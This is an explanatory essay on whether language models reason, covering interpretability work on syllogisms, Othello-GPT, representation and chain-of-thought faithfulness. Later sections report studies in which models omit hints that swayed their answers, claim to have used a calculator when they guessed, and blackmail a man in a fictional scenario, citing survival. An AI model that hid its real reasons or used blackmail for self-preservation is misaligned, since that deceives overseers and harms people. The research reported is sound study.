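Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a logical procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and checked whether it assigned C, the right answer, a higher probability than B.

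The circuit works by correcting a mistake. The early layers favour B, because "A are" was followed by B in the first premise. Other components then detect that B appears in both premises, and one of them, an attention head in the eleventh layer, makes B less likely. Later components move information about C to the end of the sentence, and C becomes more probable than B.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of chosen components with their averages, which removed what those components contributed on a particular input. The model did worse when they did this to the circuit, but as well as before when they did it to everything else. These results held when they used numbers instead of letters or wrote "each A is B" instead of "all A are B", so the circuit looks content-independent so far.

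They then used real words. With true premises, such as "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal", the circuit was still necessary, and it largely restored the model's performance on its own. With false premises, such as "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer enough on its own. Other parts of the model that had learned facts about the world also affected the answer.

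Another experiment confirmed this by changing the group that an argument was about, such as the pilots in "All pilots are people. All people are blond". This change should make no difference to the last step. It hardly affected the model's preference for the right answer when the terms were letters, but reduced it considerably when they were words. A mechanism of this kind could produce content effects like those that Lampinen and colleagues found, because a content-independent procedure and learned associations would both influence the answer.

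But the circuit probably does not follow a rule of logic. Fifteen forms of syllogism are valid without further assumptions, and GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60% on only four of them. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. The model scored 4% on one of the others, a form most people find easy: "All cats are mammals. No lizards are mammals. Therefore, no lizards are cats."

Suppressing a repeated term also looks risky. In "All A are B. All C are B", B appears twice, but nothing follows about whether A are C. A model that always suppressed the repeated term and named the remaining one would draw a conclusion anyway. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so we do not know whether GPT-2 Medium would make this mistake. They say the mechanism differs from how a human expert would apply rules of inference.

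The circuit works for arbitrary letters, so it is content-independent in that sense, but it is a shortcut for certain kinds of argument, and knowledge about the world can override it. Several other small models, including Llama 3.2 1B, have a similar mechanism. Two small Qwen models suppressed the repeated term in a different place and got 90% of the arguments with false premises right, so GPT-2's weakness does not affect all models equally.

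### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square grid. Every move must capture a line of one or more of the opponent's pieces by trapping it between two of the player's own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of random legal moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but its predicted moves were legal more than 99% of the time.

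To test whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. The probes could tell what was on each square. When the researchers edited the activations so that a piece appeared to change colour, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a powerful probe might itself compute the board from the list of moves. This was a concern at first because simple probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained simple probes to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white, and accuracy rose above 99%. Editing the activations along the directions these probes found also changed the predicted moves.

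*MetaOthello* (2026) extends this to models that learn several versions of the rules at once. To change a square, the researchers add a multiple of the probe's direction for that square to the activations at each layer:

h → h + γw

Here h is the list of activations, w is the direction for, say, "this square is yours", and γ sets the size of the change. On games with altered rules, the directions the researchers found using the normal rules worked about as well as directions found for those games. This suggests the model used largely the same picture of the board for both kinds of game.

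Othello-GPT probably works out what is on the board by using a great many local rules, according to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. This is often but not always true, and later layers correct the mistakes. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because a corner is never a legal move at the start of a game.

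Other rules use the board to find legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of pieces that make a move legal. For about three-quarters of them, the researchers found neurons in three of the model's eight layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. In one layer, they could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons fairly well with short rules such as "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one after is mine".

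To test the rules, Singh and colleagues disabled the neurons for one pattern and looked at positions where that pattern made a move legal. With squares near the centre excluded, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of these positions, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore describe roughly what the neurons do. But the probability usually did not fall that far, so they conclude that the model also has other ways of predicting the move.

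Othello-GPT thus has a representation of the board that it uses consistently, but it updates and reads that representation with a patchwork of rules. Sceptics can reasonably emphasise the patchwork, since a short program could find the legal moves without error, while Othello-GPT has thousands of rules and still occasionally makes a mistake.

Several readers of the 2024 report doubted that this contrast is that sharp. One pointed out that circuits that add numbers exactly and in parallel also consist of many simple local operations, so anyone looking at the parts might see "no algorithm in sight". If a short description could generate all the rules, they might be a single algorithm that the model runs in parallel. Another reader noted that working through a game move by move can take 60 steps, while Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A collection of approximate rules may be close to the best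 that such a network can do.

This is a good objection to treating every large collection of rules as a failure to find an algorithm. But it doesn't show that Othello-GPT's rules have a short description, and the model's mistakes suggest that at least some of those rules are only approximations. Llama makes mistakes more often in arithmetic, and the case for a patchwork is stronger there.

### When an internal state represents something

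So far we have described activations as representing Texas or the colour of a piece. A sceptic may object that this is only a manner of speaking, and that the model really stores and looks up sequences of words. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations explain at least some of what models do, and offers four conditions that are together enough for a system to have a representation R of some feature z:

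- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways that relate to z.
- R plays a role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

"Information" has a precise meaning here. It is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about z:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) measures how uncertain we are about z, and H(z | R) measures the uncertainty that remains once we know R. If a square in Othello is equally likely to be mine or yours, H(z) is 1 bit. If we can always tell which it is from a pattern of activations, no uncertainty remains, and the pattern carries 1 bit of information about the square.

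Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, because almost everything carries information about something. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. But someone who uses the map to find a street relies only on its information about streets, so on Yetman's account the map does not represent the ink. Requiring that the information be used also answers the complaint that researchers call anything between a network's input and its output a representation.

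The internal board in Othello-GPT does well on these conditions. Probes can read it, and editing it changes the predicted moves as a change to the real board would. A lookup table of legal moves would fail these conditions because it has no separate state for the colour of a piece. The Texas features also do well.

Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. If a frog's neurons respond to both flies and bees, we need a reason to call the response to bees a mistake rather than a correct detection of a small flying insect. A common answer is that evolution or learning has given the neurons the function of detecting flies. Training could likewise give functions to a language model's internal states. In Othello-GPT, a local rule can lead the model to represent a piece as the wrong colour until later layers correct it, which looks like a mistake of this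 kind.

A model can have representations and still use shortcuts, since Othello-GPT's local rules operate on its representation of the board. Having representations is also not the same as reasoning. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board representation to play out possible continuations and choose between them. Yetman leaves open whether a language model's representations are about the world or only about text. But the argument does show that "it looks up likely words" is the wrong description of how these systems get some of their answers.

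### From small networks to reasoning models

Othello-GPT and the model that follows variables each learned a single artificial task from data that researchers designed for it. They show that a transformer can acquire an internal representation of the board or a content-independent procedure by learning to predict tokens, so the training objective does not rule out either. But they are not evidence that a model trained on the internet has learned such things, since many other habits also help to predict ordinary text.

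There is some evidence that the results carry over to models that learned from ordinary text. Wu and colleagues cite Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that every sufficiently large model they examined in the Pythia and Llama families marked which things belonged together. If a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, such a model attaches one internal tag to "Alice" and "Paris" and another to "Bob" and "Rome". The tags still worked when the researchers moved them from one task to another. This is a general way of keeping track of such pairings, but it is only one part of reasoning.

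It's unclear whether larger models replace their shortcuts with general procedures. As Kim and colleagues went from smaller to larger versions of GPT-2, more components contributed to the answers, and they suspect that knowledge about the world was having a greater effect. But the bag of heuristics in arithmetic appeared in a model with 70 billion parameters as well as in smaller ones.

Reasoning models raise a further difficulty, because almost all the circuits described so far produce a one-word or one-number answer without a written chain of thought. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) studied what a chain of thought adds by looking at behaviour rather than circuits. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons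 unavailable in each round, and then has to name the biased one.

The ideal way to use the evidence is the same whichever buttons are involved. Suppose button A has shown red on all three of its presses, B has shown green once, and nobody has pressed C or D. If A is the biased button, the probability of these results is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36. If C is the biased button, the probability is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Comparing all four possibilities gives a probability of about 73% that A is the biased button.

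People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both named the right button in about 61% of games, compared with 25% for guessing. Models that wrote little or no chain of thought did hardly any better in long games than in short ones, so they mostly failed to use the extra evidence. Reasoning models did improve with more evidence, and writing more brought their conclusions closer to the ideal. Writing more helped much less with choosing which button to press, and the best quarter of human players were clearly better at this than any model.

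These results count against the idea that reasoning models only match whole problems to remembered ones, since their answers changed appropriately with the evidence in each game. However, the results do not identify the mechanism. The researchers summarise each player's behaviour with four numbers, including one for memory, and a patchwork of shortcuts could in principle produce the same numbers as a general procedure. The models they tested are also older than the one that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

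A chain of thought could also change how we should interpret the shortcuts. A model that adds two-digit numbers by combining rough estimates with last digits might still add long numbers by writing out one column at a time and carrying. Each step could be a shortcut even if the whole procedure was content-independent. People do long addition on paper similarly, remembering that 6 and 9 make 15 and following the method for the rest. But a model would be following such a procedure only if its later steps depended on what it had written in the earlier ones.

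## Does the written chain of thought produce the answer?

When a model writes out an addition column by column and then gives the right total, the written steps may be a report of how the model got its answer. They may be working memory, which the model uses in later steps whether or not anyone else could follow it. Or they may be decoration that has no effect on the answer.

A text can be a report without being working memory, or working memory without being a report. A newspaper's account of a football match describes the match but didn't affect the score. A shopping list affects what someone buys but doesn't explain how they decided what to buy. Sceptics often show that a chain of thought is a poor report and conclude that it doesn't affect the answer, but the model may still be using it as working memory.

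### Why writing steps down helps

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a prompt lists a thousand swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". Most people would follow the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately must work out the ball's final position in a fixed number of layers, perhaps 48. It can combine some swaps in parallel, but if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, a transformer with any fixed number of layers will fail when the list is long enough.

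If the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, the problem becomes easy, because each new step needs only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps in general. They treat a transformer as a function f that takes a text and returns the next token. Running it repeatedly gives

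f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

where x is the input and the dot means adding the new token to the end. What the transformer can do depends on how many tokens it may write before answering:

- With none, it can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which probably excludes the cups.
- With a number that grows like the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 tokens for an input of 1,000), it gains very little.
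- With a number proportional to the input's length, it can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a limited number of states. The cups are an example, with one state for each position of the ball.
- With a number that grows like some power of the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows like some power of the input's length.

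The last two results rest on a proof that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t intermediate tokens.

The proofs use an idealised transformer with simplified attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling activations. They show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. But the general idea doesn't depend on these details. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues, which assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision. There too, a chain of thought lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

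A language model takes the text it has already written as input, so the computation that produces an answer may run through thousands of passes. The fact that each next-token computation is short therefore doesn't show that the model is incapable of long reasoning.

### Memory that nobody else can read

Working memory only has to make sense to its user. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask us to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory of our work every ten seconds. In each interval we can read the board and add one word. We would probably write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out the calculations we did in our heads. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

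They also give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), each from those before it. It gets 42 by adding 1 × 14, 1 × 5, 2 × 2, 5 × 1 and 14 × 1. The program needs the earlier numbers, but we can't tell from the list what it did with them. Another program could add 10 to each number when it writes the list, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 when it reads the list back. This program would work just as well, but anyone who took its list at face value would be wrong about every number.

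Levy and colleagues conclude that we should think of the tokens in a chain of thought as the state of a computation, not an explanation of it. Their examples show that the text *could* be in a private code, but they aren't evidence that it usually is. A model learns to write from text in which "14" means 14, so using the ordinary meaning may well be easiest.

The whiteboard comparison is also misleading in one respect, because a transformer's later passes can use the activations at earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute these activations from the text, so they add no information for the model. The model is more like a person who rereads the board and has all their earlier thoughts again. A human reader can't recompute the activations from the text, so nobody reading the first line of Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet could have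 seen that the model was already preparing to end the second with "rabbit".

This weakens Kambhampati's argument that after R1 writes "aha", the next pass differs from the last only in having one more token to read. That is true of the input, but activations at earlier tokens might already represent that a step had gone wrong, and "aha" might be the model's response to that. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether this happens.

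### Dots and mismatched mazes

In 2024 researchers at New York University found that a transformer could sometimes do as well with a string of dots as with a readable chain of thought. Quanta Magazine quotes William Merrill, who worked on that study and on the proofs above: "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." The dots did contribute to the answer, though. Kempt and Lavie (2026) note in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the model could not do the task when it had neither the dots nor a chain of thought.

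A likely explanation is that every extra token, whatever it is, lets the transformer do a little more computation. But a dot can't record where the ball is, because the dot is the same wherever the ball is. Dots should therefore help with work that a model can do in parallel, but not with problems like the cups.

Kambhampati's group tested the importance of meaning on a larger scale in the experiments that *Beyond Semantics* describes. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a search through it and a correct path. The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the square n with the lowest value of

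f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the distance from the start to the square, and h(n) is the estimated distance from the square to the goal. A square 6 steps from the start and an estimated 4 from the goal scores 6 + 4 = 10, so A* explores it before a square that scores 12. A program can check every step in a record of this search, but not in the pages of English that R1 writes.

A model trained only on mazes and paths solved 10% of new mazes. One also trained on the search records solved 79.9%, and 97.7% of its correct paths came after a completely valid record. The researchers then paired each maze in the training data with the search record from a different maze. A model trained on this data solved 83.3% of new mazes, although none of its records was valid. On another kind of maze, with randomly placed walls, shuffling the records this way raised the score from 56.2% to 89.1%.

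Further training that rewarded only correct paths had a similar effect. It raised the unshuffled random-wall model's score from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of its correct paths that followed a valid record from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results are the best evidence for the view that the meaning of a trace doesn't matter. They show that a transformer can benefit from writing text that is false of the problem it is solving. But they compare models with different training, so they don't show whether the model that wrote valid traces was using them. To find out, we would have to change those traces while the model was working and see whether its answers changed.

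### Hints that the text leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models' written chains of thought leave out influences on their answers. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes the test, in which researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One of the six kinds of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the reason, so a complete chain of thought would mention it.

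According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, R1 disclosed its use of the hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time. The rates fell to 29% and 20% for potentially harmful prompts, and the models also disclosed them less often on harder questions.

Both models date from early 2025, and results vary considerably between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three reasoning models, including R1, substantially more faithful than comparable models without the extra training. That study tested only one kind of hint.

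The interpretability researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin also found a case where the model's written steps differed from its internal ones. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which does give 4, but internally it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that, when the user suggested no answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator but had actually guessed. On a simpler problem, its written steps did match its internal ones.

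*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. Suppose a colleague suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, who then checks the patient's symptoms and agrees. If the doctor's notes list only the symptoms, they leave out the colleague's suggestion, but the symptoms may still be why the doctor reached that diagnosis. Mentioning a hint can also mislead, since a model might repeat the hint without relying on it.

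Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how a hint affects the answer when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output, and chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, then repeated this with more and more of the text.

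The model gave the hinted answer more often as more sentences were copied. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model had never seen the hint in these trials, so the copied text must have carried the hint's influence and affected the answer.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint seems to affect many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The hint distorts the reasoning without replacing it, much as the teacher's fondness for her pupil distorts her judgement.

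### Taking sentences out

If a chain of thought is working memory, changing it should change the answer. The first tests had mixed results. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues corrupted models' chains of thought and found that on many tasks the models' answers did not depend on the text. In the same year, Gao found that some GPT models still solved arithmetic word problems after he changed a number in an intermediate step by up to 3.

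*Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* also notes an objection to reading too much into such tests: an answer can depend on a text without the text correctly describing the computation, and vice versa.

A model may also notice a changed number and silently correct it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model write its own replacement sentences. They used the same 14-billion-parameter model on 10 hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before it, writing a replacement each time, and 100 times from just after it. They compared the final answers, counting only replacements that differed in meaning from the original.

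Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step made the most difference. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations made less, apparently because the plan had already determined which calculations would follow.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In the thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct final answer rose sharply. The model then got 419,430 in decimal and 19 binary digits. It noted the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, rechecked its arithmetic and explained that leading zeros do not count.

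The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. When they blocked the sentence in which the model decided to recheck the 20, this affected the sentence in which it noted the conflict. Blocking the sentence about the conflict affected the model's later return to it. The steps therefore depended on one another roughly as a reader would expect. This is only one example, and Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. They also warn that blocking attention puts the model in conditions that did not occur in its training.

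Macar and colleagues later found that the effect of adding text to a chain of thought depends heavily on where the text comes from. They studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, and added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns to the models' chains of thought. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from elsewhere had little effect on the rate of blackmail, but sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Earlier experiments that inserted text the model had not generated may therefore have underestimated how much models rely on what they write.

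Removing a sentence isn't always enough, because a model may make the same point again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until an idea had disappeared from the whole text. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect, and the model seems to have used that plan as working memory. The remark about survival seems to have had little to do with the choice, even though it reads like the motive.

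### Settling on an answer early

Part of a chain of thought can matter even if the rest does not. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on problems in mathematics, logic and science. After each sentence of a chain of thought, they made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence in that answer, pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase

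Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If a model's confidence after four successive sentences is 20%, 25%, 90% and 92%, the boundary is the third sentence. Confidence usually rose abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the text after that looked like careful checking, but the answer stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps "epiphenomenal", a term philosophers use for something that has causes but no effects.

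They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and stopped the text there, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary instead. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The earlier text clearly affects the answer. It also contains real revisions, since the models sometimes had high confidence in one answer before switching to another. Solutions by gpt-oss-20b that included such a temporary answer were more than twice as long as those that didn't.

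But "epiphenomenal" is too strong a word for the later text, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases. A check should also leave a correct answer unchanged. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets the same total keeps their answer, but they would have changed it if they had found a mistake. Scalena and colleagues themselves caution that the later steps might have other uses, and that forcing an answer may make a model commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

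Forcing an answer can also hide the importance of a plan. In the binary-digits problem, Bogdan and colleagues found that this method missed the importance of the thirteenth sentence, which proposes converting to decimal, because the proposal doesn't improve the model's answer until later.

Other studies put the decision earlier or later. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a model as settled only if interrupting its reasoning at every later point also gives the correct answer. By that standard, the models it examined mostly settled near the end of their reasoning. It adds that finding information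 about an answer inside a model does not mean that the model has decided on that answer.

Scalena and colleagues also left out problems that the models could solve without a chain of thought, so their figures don't measure how often the whole text is unnecessary. It is probably often unnecessary when the question is easy. Adding 2 and 3 doesn't require working memory, so a model that writes three paragraphs about it probably isn't using them to get the answer.

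### Is it a mistake to call it reasoning?

Kambhampati and colleagues think that calling these texts "reasoning traces" is wishful and gives people false confidence. They object mainly to the assumption that the text means to the model what it means to a reader. They explicitly exempt research into how the tokens help the model, citing *Thought Anchors* as an example.

In one study by Kambhampati and colleagues, R1's long texts were the most useful for training another model, but people rated them lowest for interpretability. In another, people who saw a chain of thought or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers. DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate text, and its accuracy fell when the company trained it to write readable English. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking solutions directly instead of trusting the text that precedes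 them, which is good advice whether or not models reason.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that a chain of thought is a prompt augmentation, meaning extra text that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

T is the task, PA is the added text, and Sol means that the model's output solves the task. This formula does not require the added text to make sense to a person.

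A chain of thought may be a prompt augmentation, but it could still be reasoning. "The ball is now under cup 3" is a prompt augmentation that makes a correct answer more likely because it gives the ball's location. Calling the added text a prompt augmentation leaves out why it helps, just as "it predicts the next token" leaves out how a model makes that prediction.

Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may make sense to people, but say this may be accidental. The maze results support them, since the apparent meaning of the text was irrelevant there. The blackmail experiments count against them. The researchers chose sentences for their meaning in English, and the sentences changed the model's decisions in the direction that meaning suggests, which we would not expect if the models were using a private code. The ordinary meaning of the text therefore seems to be often a guide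 to its effects, but an unreliable one.

Kempt and Lavie defend a broader use of the word "reasoning". They accept that reasoning models imitate people thinking out loud and lack understanding and common sense. But they define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". Children also learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults often use methods they could not justify. On this view, a model that imitates the steps of reasoning and uses its own output to correct itself is reasoning.

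Their argument works for some imitations and not others. An actor playing a mathematician may copy equations onto a blackboard, but the last line is there because it was in the script. A student who copies the teacher's method of long division without knowing why it works is still dividing. Each of the student's steps depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake in the second line will usually spoil the answer, whereas the actor could make the same mistake and still finish correctly.

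The maze model that learned from mismatched records resembles the actor, at least if we take its records to be about the maze. The model that worked out the number of binary digits is more like the student. Whether the student is reasoning depends on which account of inference we accept. Boghossian would require the student to take each line as supporting the next, but Kempt and Lavie's definition does not. Their definition also leaves open what counts as a system's own intellectual capacity, and a sceptic may deny that a language model has any such capacity.

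### Other reasons the text doesn't mention

It is tempting to argue from an unfaithful chain of thought to the absence of reasoning:

1. The reasons stated in the text did not produce the answer.
2. If any reasons had produced the answer, the text would have stated them.

Therefore no reasons produced the answer.

The experiments with hints often support the first premise, but the second is false of people and even less plausible for models. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings did not mention position, but they may still have been comparing quality. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried a 1 when it had combined a rough estimate with the last digits, which is also a method of adding.

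Training like R1's rewards only the solution, so it does little to make a model write out its real reasons. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that such training encourages faithful chains of thought. We should expect some unfaithful text whether or not the model reasons, so finding it is weak evidence that the model doesn't reason.

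Sometimes the written chain of thought leaves out what would be a good reason for the answer. Suppose a model answers (B) because the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured (B), and then explains its answer with a paragraph about enzymes. The paragraph misrepresents why the model chose (B). But a professor's opinion is evidence, and a person who relied on it would have had a reason, even if they didn't admit it.

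The cosine problem shows why we have to look at each case. With the user's answer in the prompt, the model divided 4 by 5 to find a number that would lead to 4. This was a sensible way to reach the user's answer, though a bad way to find a cosine, and the result depended on the numbers in the right way. Without the user's answer, the model guessed, and there may have been no reason for the number it wrote. Both chains of thought were unfaithful, so we can't tell from unfaithfulness alone which answer had a reason behind it.

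A sceptic can fairly reply that anyone who says there were other reasons now has to find them in what the model computed. Once we know that a text misdescribes how a model reached its answer, we can't use that text as evidence of reasoning, however sensible it sounds.

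## What could looking inside a model settle?

If a model's written reasons may be inaccurate, we have to look for its real reasons in what it computes. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that good test results would not be enough to show that a model thinks. When a child passes an intelligence test, we have good grounds for thinking that the child's brain is doing much the same as an adult's would. We have no such grounds with a language model, which runs on silicon and was trained on a huge amount of internet text, so the same score is weaker evidence of thought.

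Anyone who looks inside a model finds only lists of numbers. To show that the model carried a digit or relied on a premise, a researcher has to show that some of those numbers function as that digit or premise.

### Information a model has but does not use

Probes, like those that read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, can find information that a network never uses. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network for which a perfect probe would be misleading. The network takes three whole numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. Of its three internal units, the first holds a + b, the second a + b + c, and the third c. The output copies the second unit, and the other two have no effect on it.

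Given a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the network outputs 6. A probe could read a + b from the first unit and c from the third without error. We can't conclude from this that the network adds a and b first and then adds c, because it still outputs 6 when we set the first unit to 100.

Information that looks like a model's reason for an answer may have played no part in producing it. Suppose a probe can detect from a model's activations that a patient's blood pressure is high. The model may still have reached its diagnosis without using that fact, just as a doctor may recognise an illness from the patient's walk and then cite a blood test.

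### Swapping one partial sum for another

To find out whether a network really adds a and b first, we need an experiment in which this hypothesis predicts something unusual. The hypothesis is that the network follows a two-step algorithm:

S = a + b

output = S + c

Geiger and colleagues test it with what they call an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activations at the place where we think it holds S. If we are right, they represent 9.
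3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones.

The network should now add 9 to 3 and output 12. More generally, if the second input is a′, b′ and c′, the output should be a′ + b′ + c. The tiny network fails this test, because swapping its first unit leaves the output at 6.

The prediction is impressive because 12 is the wrong answer for both inputs. Damaging a network often makes it give wrong answers, but those answers are very unlikely to regularly match the algorithm's predictions by chance.

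However, one successful swap proves little. With these inputs, we would also get 12 if the swapped activations held b + c (1 + 5 + 6) or a + c (4 + 2 + 6), because each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first. If the second input is 4, 6 and 9 instead, we would get 13 if the activations held a + b, 16 if they held b + c, and 15 if they held a + c. When every number is a single digit, there are a million ways to choose the two inputs, and the swap has to work for all of them to pass a complete test.

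If it does, and a similar test finds where the network stores c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means we can match each of the algorithm's variables to a separate part of the network's state, so that changing a variable and changing its matching part always have corresponding effects. The network may be far more complicated than the algorithm.

Nobody can try every swap on a large model, so researchers try a sample and report the proportion that turn out as predicted, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this figure to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network, but notes that the theory does not specify which swaps to try. The choice can greatly affect the score. If every number in the second input were always 3 larger than in the first, a place that held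 b + c would score 100% when tested for a + b.

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to logic. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, using pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right on a hard version of the task, and an older type of network got 46%. The researchers compared both with a procedure that works out the logical relation between matching phrases, then combines these relations to find the one between the whole sentences. Swaps inside the BERT network often had the effects that parts of this procedure predicted, while the older network showed no sign of following it. The swaps are better evidence that the BERT network uses a logical procedure than its 88% score alone, although the match was only partial.

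### When several algorithms fit

More than one algorithm may pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

Many circuits in the network each computed the function perfectly on their own. A single circuit's neurons had several consistent interpretations as steps in a logical calculation. A search for places in the network that behaved like the variables of two candidate algorithms found that both algorithms fitted perfectly, each in more than one place.

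Two different algorithms could explain how a model determines whether exactly one of A and B is true. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs yes if the first is true and the second is false. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs yes if either is true. They always give the same answers but go through different steps.

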